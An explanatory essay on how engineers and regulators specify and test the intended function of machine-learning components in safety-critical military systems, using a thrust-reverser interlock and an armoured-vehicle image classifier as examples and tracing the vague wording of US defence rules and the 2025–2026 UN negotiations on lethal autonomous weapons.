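# Specifying and assuring the intended function of machine-learning components in safety-critical military systems

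## What is an intended function, and how is one normally tested?

A component's intended function is the job that the people who commission and approve a system set for it. An altimeter's is to show height, for example, and a fuse's is to break a circuit before the wiring overheats. Military rules now require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to fulfil their intended functions, and limit these systems to "appropriate" or "well-defined" uses. A fault in a safety-critical system could kill people, wreck an aircraft or cause an unintended attack, so before the system enters service, someone has to show that each part will do its job. Engineers have decades of experience doing this with ordinary hardware and software, but far less with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and which are usually neural networks in this setting. Learned components include image classifiers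 and flight controllers, which developers train for one task, and large language models, which people use for many.

For ordinary software, engineers start from the system's purpose and list its hazards, the conditions that can lead to death, injury, damage or an unintended attack. They write a safety requirement for each hazard, then break it down into specifications for individual components. A specification states the required behaviour precisely enough to decide whether a given behaviour meets it. Programmers write code to the specification, and testers check the code against it. Engineers can then trace any line of code back to the requirement that made it necessary, and from there to the hazard behind that requirement.

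### A thrust reverser, from purpose to test

A thrust reverser turns a jet engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after touchdown. If it opens in flight, the crew may lose the aircraft. US airworthiness rules, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), cover reversers meant only for use on the ground. The maker must either show that the aircraft would keep flying and land safely after a reversal in the air, or assume that it would not and meet the standard for catastrophic failures.

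If the maker takes the second option, the safety requirement is that the reversers should be available only on the ground. *The importance of intent*, a 2019 University of York post by Rob Ashmore of the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes how this requirement becomes a component specification. Engineers can't code "on the ground" directly, so they might fit a switch that closes under weight to each main undercarriage strut, and have the software declare "ground" when both switches are closed. Because a switch can break, they also accept one closed switch if the wheel on that side is turning faster than some threshold. If L and R mean that the left and right switches are closed, and l and r mean that the left and right wheels are turning fast enough, the component specification is to declare "ground" if (L and R), or (L and l), or (R and r).

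Ashmore then considers a crosswind landing on a wet runway. In the crosswind, the pilot may land banked, with weight on only one strut, and on the wet runway the wheels may skim over the water instead of turning. If both happen, L is true while R, l and r are all false, so the software keeps the reversers locked when the aircraft needs them. Accepting one switch alone would unlock the reversers in that landing, but it would also let a single jammed switch unlock them at cruising height. Changes that make one of these errors less likely tend to make the other more likely.

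Testing, by contrast, is easy because four yes-or-no inputs make only sixteen combinations. A tester can run all of them and compare the results with the specification. Checking that a system meets its specification is called verification. The software could pass all sixteen tests and still leave the crew without reversers in the wet crosswind, because the specification is wrong. Catching that error takes validation, which means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, meet the real need. The rules also require a safeguard besides the software, a positive lock on the reverse-thrust lever that the crew must clear with a separate, deliberate movement.

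### The phrase in aviation rules

In Part 25 of the US aviation regulations, which covers large civil aeroplanes, section 25.1301 requires each item of installed equipment to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". Section 25.1309 requires equipment to "perform as intended" in the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions if certification requires the equipment or if its improper functioning would reduce safety. Other equipment only has to avoid causing harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sharpened this distinction by removing an older requirement that all equipment "function properly when installed". For example, a seat-back screen may now fail to perform its intended function as long as the failure endangers nobody.

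Neither section lists any functions. In practice, the manufacturer states what an item is for, and the regulator judges the item against that statement. The conditions in which the item must work are more closely defined. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance for section 25.1309, they cover the full normal operating envelope in the flight manual, any changes to that envelope in emergency procedures, and outside conditions that the aeroplane can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence and lightning.

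The guidance also sets probability limits for failures, which it defines as occurrences after which a part "no longer functions as intended". A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aeroplane, must have a probability no greater than on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. The limit is one in ten million for hazardous conditions and one in a hundred thousand for major ones. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic condition by combining the probabilities of independent failures instead of measuring it in flight. In one of the FAA's examples, the aeroplane is lost only if a hidden fault, present one time in a thousand, is combined with a second failure that occurs at a rate of one in a million per hour.

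That arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break, but not mistakes in requirements, design or code, which are there from the first day. The FAA notes that exhaustive tests and direct inspection have traditionally caught such mistakes in simple systems. For complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states of the system, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The FAA therefore uses development assurance, in which the manufacturer validates that the requirements are complete and correct and verifies that the design meets them, with more rigor when the possible consequences are worse. Confidence in complex software thus already rests on the chain as well as on the tests at the end of it, and a component without the chain lacks part of that basis.

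### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The standards that govern this work run to long lists of activities. In December 2015 the FAA convened engineers from government and industry to find out what all the activities were for. The group settled on three "Overarching Properties", which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains for NASA:

- *Intent*: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete when set against what its stakeholders need, including the needs that safety engineers and regulators identify.
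- *Correctness*: the product matches that record under foreseeable operating conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The reverser that stays locked in a wet crosswind has correctness but lacks intent. Innocuity would matter if the makers had reused another aircraft's control unit, which still contained a maintenance mode that could open the reversers. Holloway gives such reuse as one of the main reasons for including innocuity as the third property. The group deliberately left the words "requirement", "verification" and "validation" out of its definitions because engineers in different fields already give them different meanings.

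The three properties are not official guidance, and Holloway concedes that nobody has yet shown conclusively that they are sufficient. They also assume that stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want, which applicants have to state but not justify. This assumption is nearly harmless for a thrust reverser, because pilots and engineers can explain what "on the ground" means if questioned closely about cases such as landing in a crosswind. It is a much larger assumption when stakeholders must describe what a tank looks like from the air.

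### A classifier that flags armoured vehicles

For example, an uncrewed aircraft with a camera might patrol a road in a war zone. It carries an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier gives each vehicle in view a score between 0 and 1, and when the score passes a threshold, a box appears around the vehicle on the operator's screen. The classifier's purpose is to draw the operator's attention to armoured vehicles in more footage than a person could watch closely. It does not release weapons. Its users are the operator and the commander who acts on the operator's reports, neither of whom built it.

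The detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a tractor, a bus or an ambulance, or it can miss an armoured vehicle. A false alarm wastes attention at best, and at worst starts a sequence of decisions that ends in an attack on civilians. After a miss, friendly troops may go down a road with tanks on it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, a trade-off similar to the one the reverser's designers faced.

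The share of the classifier's flags that are wrong depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier. Suppose that one vehicle in a thousand is armoured, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 vehicles, it flags 95 of the 100 armoured ones and 999 others, so fewer than one flag in ten is right. On a road where half the traffic is armoured, about 99% of the same classifier's flags would be right. The operator needs to know where the classifier will fly to judge how far to trust its flags, so a statement of its intended function is badly incomplete without that information.

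### Ranking the hazard and the software

The US Department of Defense ranks hazards like these with the standard MIL-STD-882. Edition E dates from May 2012, and the version in force includes a first change dated 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A 2024 briefing to the NDIA, a defence-industry association, links that change to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. It also describes a working group that was preparing to ask outside standards bodies whether they could write or adapt a standard to meet the department's needs.

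Under edition E of the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), engineers rate the severity of each hazard as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A single death is enough for a catastrophic rating, which is a lower threshold than the FAA's. Engineers also rate the hazard's probability as frequent, probable, occasional, remote or improbable, with a separate level for hazards they have eliminated. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard is high risk if it is frequent, probable or occasional, serious risk if it is remote, and still medium risk if it is improbable.

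Software fits this scheme badly because a newly written program has no historical failure rate. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control. Control and severity together determine a "criticality index", which sets how much work the developer must do. For a catastrophic hazard, this works as follows.

| Control category | Role of the software | Index | Work required |
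|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no opportunity for safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | As above |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
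| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | None that bears on safety | 5 | None specific to safety |

Where the vehicle classifier belongs in this table depends mostly on how people use its output. A developer could argue for category 4 because a box on a screen is only information. Category 3 seems more accurate if commanders use the flags to choose targets and several independent checks take place between a flag and a strike. If the operator has only a few seconds and no other information, there is a strong case for category 2, which would bring the most demanding index. The software is identical in all three cases, so the ranking is only as good as the assumptions about how operators will behave when they are busy.

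### How a neural network gets its behaviour

No programmer writes the part of the classifier that tells a tank from a tractor. A neural network is a very long formula. It multiplies the brightness values of a picture's pixels by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. It repeats these steps through many layers to produce a score. The weights start out random, so the scores are effectively random at first.

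The developers then collect a large number of pictures, and people label each one "armoured" or "not armoured". Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a group that includes engineers from Airbus, Thales and Renault, describe the general scheme, which is known as supervised learning. Call the pictures x₁ to xₙ, their labels u₁ to uₙ, and the network h_θ, where θ stands for all its weights together. Training is a search for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

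(1/n) × [loss(h_θ(x₁), u₁) + … + loss(h_θ(xₙ), uₙ)]

The loss for a picture measures how far the score is from the label. In each round, the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. After many thousands of rounds, the developers freeze the weights and install the result.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three reasons why the trained classifier can fall short of the ideal one. First, perhaps no setting of the weights in a network of this shape would reproduce the ideal (approximation error). Second, the training pictures are only a sample, so the classifier that fits them best may not be the one that fits the world best (estimation error). Third, the search may stop at weights that are not the best even for the sample (optimisation error). All three errors can occur even when the software has no programming mistakes.

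### Where the chain breaks

Engineers can complete the first steps of the chain for the classifier. Its purpose and hazards are clear enough, and they can write a safety requirement, for instance that the system shall flag no more than a stated number of civilian vehicles per hundred flying hours. The difficulty is the next step, the component specification. The reverser's engineers replaced "on the ground" with two switches and two wheel speeds, but nobody has an equivalent list for "armoured vehicle" in terms of pixels. If such a list existed, there would be little reason to train a network. Ashmore counts among the attractions of machine learning that it works where people can collect examples of the behaviour they want but cannot describe that behaviour precisely. The examples then take the place of the component specification, and the trained weights replace the code.

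A reviewer can still check every line of the network's code, which multiplies, adds and compares numbers. The same code would run a network that sorts chest X-rays, and no line of it corresponds to the requirement about civilian vehicles. Code analysis, which MIL-STD-882 reserves for the most critical software, would show that the arithmetic is right, but not whether the network will draw a box around a bus.

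Exhaustive testing cannot fill the gap. The interlock had sixteen possible inputs. The number of possible small colour pictures, of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 360,000 digits. Almost all of those pictures are meaningless noise, but no one can list the meaningful ones.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list four assumptions of traditional safety engineering: a responsible human to fall back on, deterministic behaviour as the basis for testing, well-defined operating contexts, and a correct and complete specification before the system goes into operation. They argue that none of these still holds for AI systems. Their claim about determinism seems too strong, at least for a classifier with frozen weights, which will generally give the same picture the same score every time. But a tester can't infer from the result on one input how the classifier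 will handle another. The interlock's specification treats all wheel speeds above the threshold alike, and a tester can read the code to confirm that the software does too. No specification or readable code shows that a classifier will treat a tank in sunshine and the same tank in drizzle alike. Section 25.1302 of the civil rules requires the equipment that pilots use to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way, and it is hard to see how a manufacturer would show this for such a component by the usual means.

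Engineers who have tried the Overarching Properties on real networks have met the same obstacle. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway) summarises a case study of a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. The engineers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative enough. The same result would be worse for the vehicle classifier. Drawing a box around an ambulance is a failure of the function the operator wants, and innocuity covers only the parts of a product that nobody asked for.

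## What do military rules demand, and which words do they leave open?

Civil aviation law also uses vague wording, such as "appropriate to its intended function". Manufacturers can work with it because the FAA's guidance supplies numerical limits, the strictest being one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The main military rules on AI use similar words without the numbers, so what they require depends a good deal on who interprets them.

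### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs how the military develops, buys and uses weapons that can act without an operator. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator still selects the targets, though software may find them, track them and point them out.

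The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the vehicle classifier on an unarmed aircraft. If someone fitted a missile to that aircraft, the same classifier, with no change to its weights, would become part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because such a weapon may automate pointing out potential targets. It would then need the testing that the directive requires, but not the approval by three senior officials that many fully autonomous weapons need before formal development and again before fielding.

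The best-known phrase in the directive is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders and operators must be able to exercise over a system's use of force. The glossary defines "operator" but not "appropriate levels". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the phrase did not change in 2023 and calls it a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. To test whether a system meets this requirement, an evaluator would need to know how much judgment is appropriate for a ship's gun with four seconds to stop a missile, and how much for a drone that circles a town for an hour. The answers must differ, and the drafters probably chose the phrase to allow for that.

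Testing and training must also give confidence that systems "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Anticipated behaviour is what people expect from a component, which may be worse than what they intended. If trials show that nine in ten of the classifier's flags on civilian roads are wrong, and it does equally badly in service, it functions as anticipated. Adaptive adversaries are a further problem, because the disguise that works will tend to be one the testers did not think of.

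Systems must also be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The glossary defines failure to include any loss of "intended functionality", and says that to minimise failures means to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this does not mean driving risk as low as possible by never engaging targets. But the definitions give no rate that would make "sufficiently", "minimize" or "acceptable" measurable. The definition of an unintended engagement even includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so a tester would need to know what is acceptable both to count these events and to judge whether there are too many.

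The department seems to have recognised the gap. It made the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expected this to help answer how safe and reliable a weapon must be to win approval. The Under Secretary must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these systems. For the AI elements, the Under Secretary and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must write testable requirements for putting the department's ethical principles into practice. On a plain reading, engineers would get testable requirements for applying those principles but not for the neural network itself.

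### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 version of the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that systems functioned as anticipated. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre calls "a softer requirement". It is also more realistic, because no finite set of tests can ensure how a weapon will behave in a war. Statisticians can give "confidence" an exact meaning, for example 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one engagement in a thousand under stated conditions. The directive specifies neither a percentage nor a rate, so it leaves open how much confidence is "sufficient".

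The older verb survives in the directive's section on verification and testing, which still describes its measures as meant "to ensure" that systems function as anticipated. Nothing in the directive settles which wording prevails. The rules for senior review contain a more useful phrase than either, requiring reviewers to check before development starts that testing plans aim at a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This at least ties the amount of evidence to the potential harm, as the Pentagon's system safety standard does, but it doesn't specify how much evidence a given level of harm requires.

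Changes to an approved weapon raise a similar difficulty. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Retraining a network on a month of fresh footage may alter every weight while leaving the code and purpose unchanged. The retrained network may still score almost the same on the old test pictures. The directive gives no way to choose between comparing weights and comparing test scores, and the choice could determine whether the weapon gets another senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

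The 2023 text was probably still in force in mid-2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update, which suggests that the department had not yet rewritten them. It is unclear whether the department did so between July and December.

### Well-defined uses and intended functions

The phrase "intended functions" comes from the five AI ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to AI well beyond weapons, and the Department of Defense repeats them in full in the directive. Under the reliable principle, AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test their safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses". Under the governable principle,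 the department will design AI "to fulfill their intended functions" while keeping the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour.

The reliable principle makes the wording of the defined use very important, because the tests need only cover that use. "Flag armoured vehicles" is explicit, and most people would call it well defined until they had to decide whether it covers a burnt-out tank, a tank under snow or an old armoured car in a museum yard. A developer could narrow it to intact vehicles on paved roads, in daylight, in one region. The test results would then be more informative, but the aircraft would be useful on fewer days. Either version would satisfy the principle, which sets no minimum level of detail.

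The governable principle assumes that somebody can recognise unintended behaviour. A crash or a frozen screen is easy to recognise, but judging whether a box around a bus is unintended requires a component specification that describes the intended behaviour in enough detail to compare with what happened. The classifier has no such specification.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and other states have since endorsed, calls on states to give military AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and build it to fulfil these "intended functions". It is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Joining the two phrases blurs a useful distinction. A classifier's function is what it does with a picture, and its use is what the operator and the commander do with the resulting box. A classifier could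 perform its function well while a hurried staff used its flags as a target list.

### Four words in Geneva

States have argued about the same kind of wording at the United Nations, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

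The *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's working draft of 18 December 2025, would have banned the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. States were also to ensure that the people responsible could keep the effects "adequately anticipated and controlled", partly by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. The draft, which contained no figures, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for testing that included "realistic simulations" of use.

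It also lacked the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". In *Box IV* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked the group in March 2026 to restore them. It also asked the group to delete "significant" from a clause under which states would review only modifications with a "significant impact" on a weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects.

According to the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the words reappeared in the chair's draft of 5 June, in a provision that states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the operation of these weapons well enough. At the group's last session, on 2 September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear.

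They had a point, but a representative of the University of Nottingham proposed definitions the next day. Traceability would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability would mean understanding them. These definitions are clear enough to start work with, though predictability covers both outputs and performance, and engineers may be able to anticipate a neural network's performance without being able to anticipate each output. For example, they may expect a classifier to raise 1% false alarms on roads like the ones they tested, but not know which bus it will flag.

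Hankyoreh 21 also reports an exchange that comes closer to the real disagreement. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but the systems still had to be predictable. Both statements can be true, which leaves open how predictable the systems must be.

US rules already contain most of these words. "Traceable" and "reliable" are two of the five US principles, and the Department of Defense requires weapons to use technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel".

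### "Adequately", "sufficiently" and "realistic"

States disagreed over whether to qualify words such as "predictable" with an adverb, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the discussion on 2 September. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required, and it wanted to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently". Japan backed a similar French proposal, and the UK suggested "sufficiently" before "predictable". Ukraine accepted the draft without a qualifier because, in its view, any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon anyway.

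Australia's version was the most careful. It called for systems to be adequately predictable and explainable to inform human judgement and to keep the weapon's functioning and effects within the law. Adequacy for an operator's judgement can be tested, whereas "adequately predictable" with no stated purpose can mean anything. An experimenter could show trained operators new scenes, ask what the classifier will flag, and compare their answers with what it does flag. This would give a measure of predictability, but someone would still have to set a pass mark.

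The UK also had doubts about "traceable". Some delegations seemed to take it to mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The British delegate explained that in technical use it generally means reconstructing an AI system's data, life cycle and decision logic, and preferred to speak only of explainability. Another delegate, speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed to stop arguing about the labels and spread their substance through the text. For example, a duty to keep operational logs would cover traceability, and the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already covered predictability.

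States also disagreed about the word "realistic", which no longer appeared in the clause on simulations. Australia and Mexico wanted it restored. Ukraine insisted that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The UK doubted that simulations were necessary in every case, since other methods might establish how a weapon will perform. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed its own wording, which Singapore and Panama supported. Mexico understood that wording to introduce the idea of representativeness.

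For a learned component, "representative" is a better word than "realistic". Realism depends on how closely each simulated scene resembles a real one, while representativeness depends on how well the whole collection of scenes matches what the system will meet. Even a simulated desert that pilots couldn't tell from a real one would be a poor test for a classifier that will be used in a birch forest. The engineers in the aircraft-battery case study had the same problem with their data. The Utrecht delegate asked for tests in "representative and anticipated" environments, and warned that without such a word a state could test in a narrow range of conditions that its forces would never fight in.

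On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to a second United Nations transcript, he kept the disputed terms because many delegations attached great importance to them, and added some clarification of what they meant in context. He also changed the draft so that states would no longer have to ensure that people understood the weapon's capabilities and limits, only that these could be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure. And he replaced "substantially", which he thought unhelpfully ambiguous, with "material". The UK had argued that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with materiality. Even if they are, a reviewer would still have to decide how much a retrained network must differ from the earlier version for the difference to be material.

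### What survived

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on Friday 4 September. Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June draft and found none of the four words in it. They were removed after the chair's draft on Thursday.

The report also dropped much else, including the ban on using weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had singled out this ban as one to keep. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, and does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. The United States thought the clause duplicated another. Austria was baffled by the removal, because the clause had long been in the drafts without objection and, in Austria's view, only restated existing law. Dropping the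 ban also undid part of the Utrecht proposal, which had relied on it to preserve the substance of predictability if the word itself was cut.

The limit on the number of autonomous engagements also disappeared, along with the duty to review modified weapons and the rule against a weapon substantially changing its own mission parameters without human approval. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that Belgium had already warned the group in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

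The definition of the weapons themselves also became looser. In December, a lethal autonomous weapon system was a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Paragraph 25 of the final report requires only that the weapons and other components be "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, and with loss of life as the result. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), functional integration would have excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, but "operating together" may include it. Sari also notes that in a network where different sensors find the target on different days, it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination counts as the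 weapon.

Under this definition, the system that the vehicle classifier belongs to can change within an afternoon, which is awkward because its makers specified its function for only one system. On the unarmed aircraft, that function is to draw a person's attention. If a headquarters later feeds the classifier's flags into a network that can also fire weapons, the classifier may have become a component of an autonomous weapon, although nobody has modified it or restated its function.

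One of the sharpest disputes was over the order of three words. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", but the final text has "control and human judgement", in which "human" need not apply to the control. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful, while control is the power to act on the answer, for instance by calling off an attack. After the change, Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

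The states met again in November to decide what to do with the report. More than 100 of them wanted a new law. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's blog post *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting, attributes it mainly to Russia. The post quotes the mandate that the conference adopted instead on 21 November, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The work therefore continues under the consensus rule that led to the September deletions.

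### Is open wording a fault?

Defenders of open wording can argue that one text has to cover very different weapons. The US directive, for example, applies to both a ship's missile defences and an armed drone over a town. An error rate that is tolerable over empty sea could kill many civilians in the town, and a single limit strict enough for the town might prevent the ship from defending itself. The law of war is similarly open. A commander has to judge on the facts whether civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no treaty gives a ratio. Open wording also leaves room for weapons and test methods that the drafters could not foresee.

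Critics reply that nobody can fail such a test. One reviewer may find the vehicle classifier's error rates sufficient for a tool that only draws boxes, while another may call it reckless to use because of all its false alarms on a civilian road. Neither can use the rule to show that the other is mistaken. In practice, whoever has the authority decides, often an official in the organisation that wants the weapon. Moon A-young of the peace group Peacemomo, who watched the September session, told Hankyoreh 21 that the deletions also weaken the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

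The critics seem right that the rules set no pass mark, but the top-level text may be the wrong place to look for one. Aviation rules use equally open words, and they work because guidance supplies the figures and a regulator outside the company can refuse approval. By that standard, the US directive is stronger than its wording suggests. It names the officials who must approve a weapon and gives one of them the job of overseeing work on thresholds, though all of them belong to the department that will use the weapon. Under the UN drafts, each state would have judged its own weapons. Losing even a vague duty matters more there, because such a duty at least obliges a government to explain how it complied.

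The measurements in the table are suggestions. None of the texts prescribes them.

| Phrase | Source | What would have to be measured | Threshold given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense | The time, information and authority that operators have, and how often they catch errors planted in an exercise | No |
| "function as anticipated" | Directive 3000.09 | The gap between behaviour predicted in writing and behaviour in trials against an opposing team | No |
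| "sufficient confidence" | Directive 3000.09 | A failure rate in stated conditions, with the statistical confidence in it | No |
| "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements | Directive 3000.09 | Unintended engagements per mission or per engagement | No, but an official must oversee work on minimum thresholds |
| "explicit, well-defined uses" | 2020 principles; Political Declaration | Whether independent readers agree on which situations fall inside the stated use | No |
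| "intended functions" | 2020 principles; Political Declaration | Misses and false alarms within the stated use | No |
| "adequately anticipated and controlled" | December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS | How often commanders' forecasts of an attack's effects prove right, and how quickly they can stop it | No; limits on targets, time, area and engagements, without figures |
| "realistic simulations" | December 2025 draft | How closely simulated results match field results on the same task | No |
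| "sufficiently" predictable | UK proposal of September 2026, United Nations transcript | How well trained operators predict the system's output in new scenes | No, and the final report omits "predictable" altogether |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Final UN report, as quoted in EJIL: Talk! | Whether the linked components can complete the whole sequence without an operator | Yes-or-no test, so it needs no figure |

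## Why is it hard to write down what a learned component should do?

An official could settle some of these arguments by setting a limit, such as two false alarms per flying hour for the vehicle classifier. Testers would then need a rule for deciding which alarms are false. A box around a school bus is easy to judge, but before anyone can count errors, someone has to decide whether a box around a police riot truck or an army bulldozer with a steel-plated cab is a false alarm.

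### Examples in place of a rule

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, defines specification as conveying to a machine-learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. Its example of a fairly easy case is choosing the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light. That is easy to describe to a person who knows what traffic lights look like, but a program has only the brightness of each pixel. Images of the same tank from above at noon and from the side at dusk may have almost no pixel values in common, while images of a tank and a tractor in the same field at the same hour may share most of them. A rule based on pixel values would have to group the first two images together and separate the other two.

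Definitions in words have gaps too. "Has tracks and a turret" leaves out wheeled troop carriers. "Is protected against bullets" is closer to what a soldier means, but it includes a bank's cash vans, and armour plate often isn't visible from the air. A peacekeeping force's white armoured cars fit almost any definition. Whether the classifier should flag them depends on whether the commander wants to find every armoured vehicle or only possible threats, and the developers can't learn that from pictures.

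In practice, the people who label the training pictures end up deciding such cases. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, the safety consultancy Adelard expects inconsistencies between the training data and the designers' statement of the function, which is usually as general as "identify humans within an image". If one labeller marks armoured bulldozers and another doesn't, the data contain both rules, and the designers' statement doesn't settle which is right.

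Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a training set is no substitute for a specification. The thrust reverser's specification gives the right answer for every possible wheel speed, including speeds that nobody has tested. A training set of forty thousand labelled pictures gives the right answer only for those pictures, and it is likely to include few of the rare, dangerous cases.

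Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much verification and testing is lost without a specification. They reviewed the methods for both in ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, giving double weight to the "highly recommended" ones. Without a specification, only about half the verification methods and half the testing methods still work, even if engineers can read the component's inner logic. With a specification but no readable logic, 97% of the testing methods still work, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A typical neural network has neither a specification nor readable logic, so at most about half of the testing methods and a quarter of the verification methods can still work.

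Data are also hard to correct. A programmer who finds a mistake in the reverser's logic can change one condition and see what else depends on it. If the classifier wrongly flags a certain bus, its developers have to change the data or the training method. Adelard points out that this can alter the component's answers on every other input, in ways nobody can predict except for the simplest models.

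### What no picture shows

Some of the categories that matter most in war depend on more than what an object looks like. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, limits attacks to military objectives. An object counts as one if its "nature, location, purpose or use" makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature and can be recognised in a picture. A lorry contributes by its use if it is taking shells to an artillery battery but not if it is taking flour to a bakery, and with its load covered it looks the same in both cases.

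More training can't teach a classifier to tell apart lorries that look identical, because a classifier with frozen weights gives the same picture the same score. If three in ten of these lorries carry shells, flagging none of them gives three errors, compared with seven for flagging them all, so no classifier can do better than three errors in ten from the pictures alone.

The proportion can also change during a war. If an army runs short of transport and requisitions farm trucks, the right label for a picture of a farm truck changes while the picture stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this concept shift. It differs from covariate shift, in which the scenery changes but the relation between pictures and labels stays the same. Developers can prepare for snow by collecting pictures of snow, but they need intelligence reports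 to know how farm trucks are currently being used.

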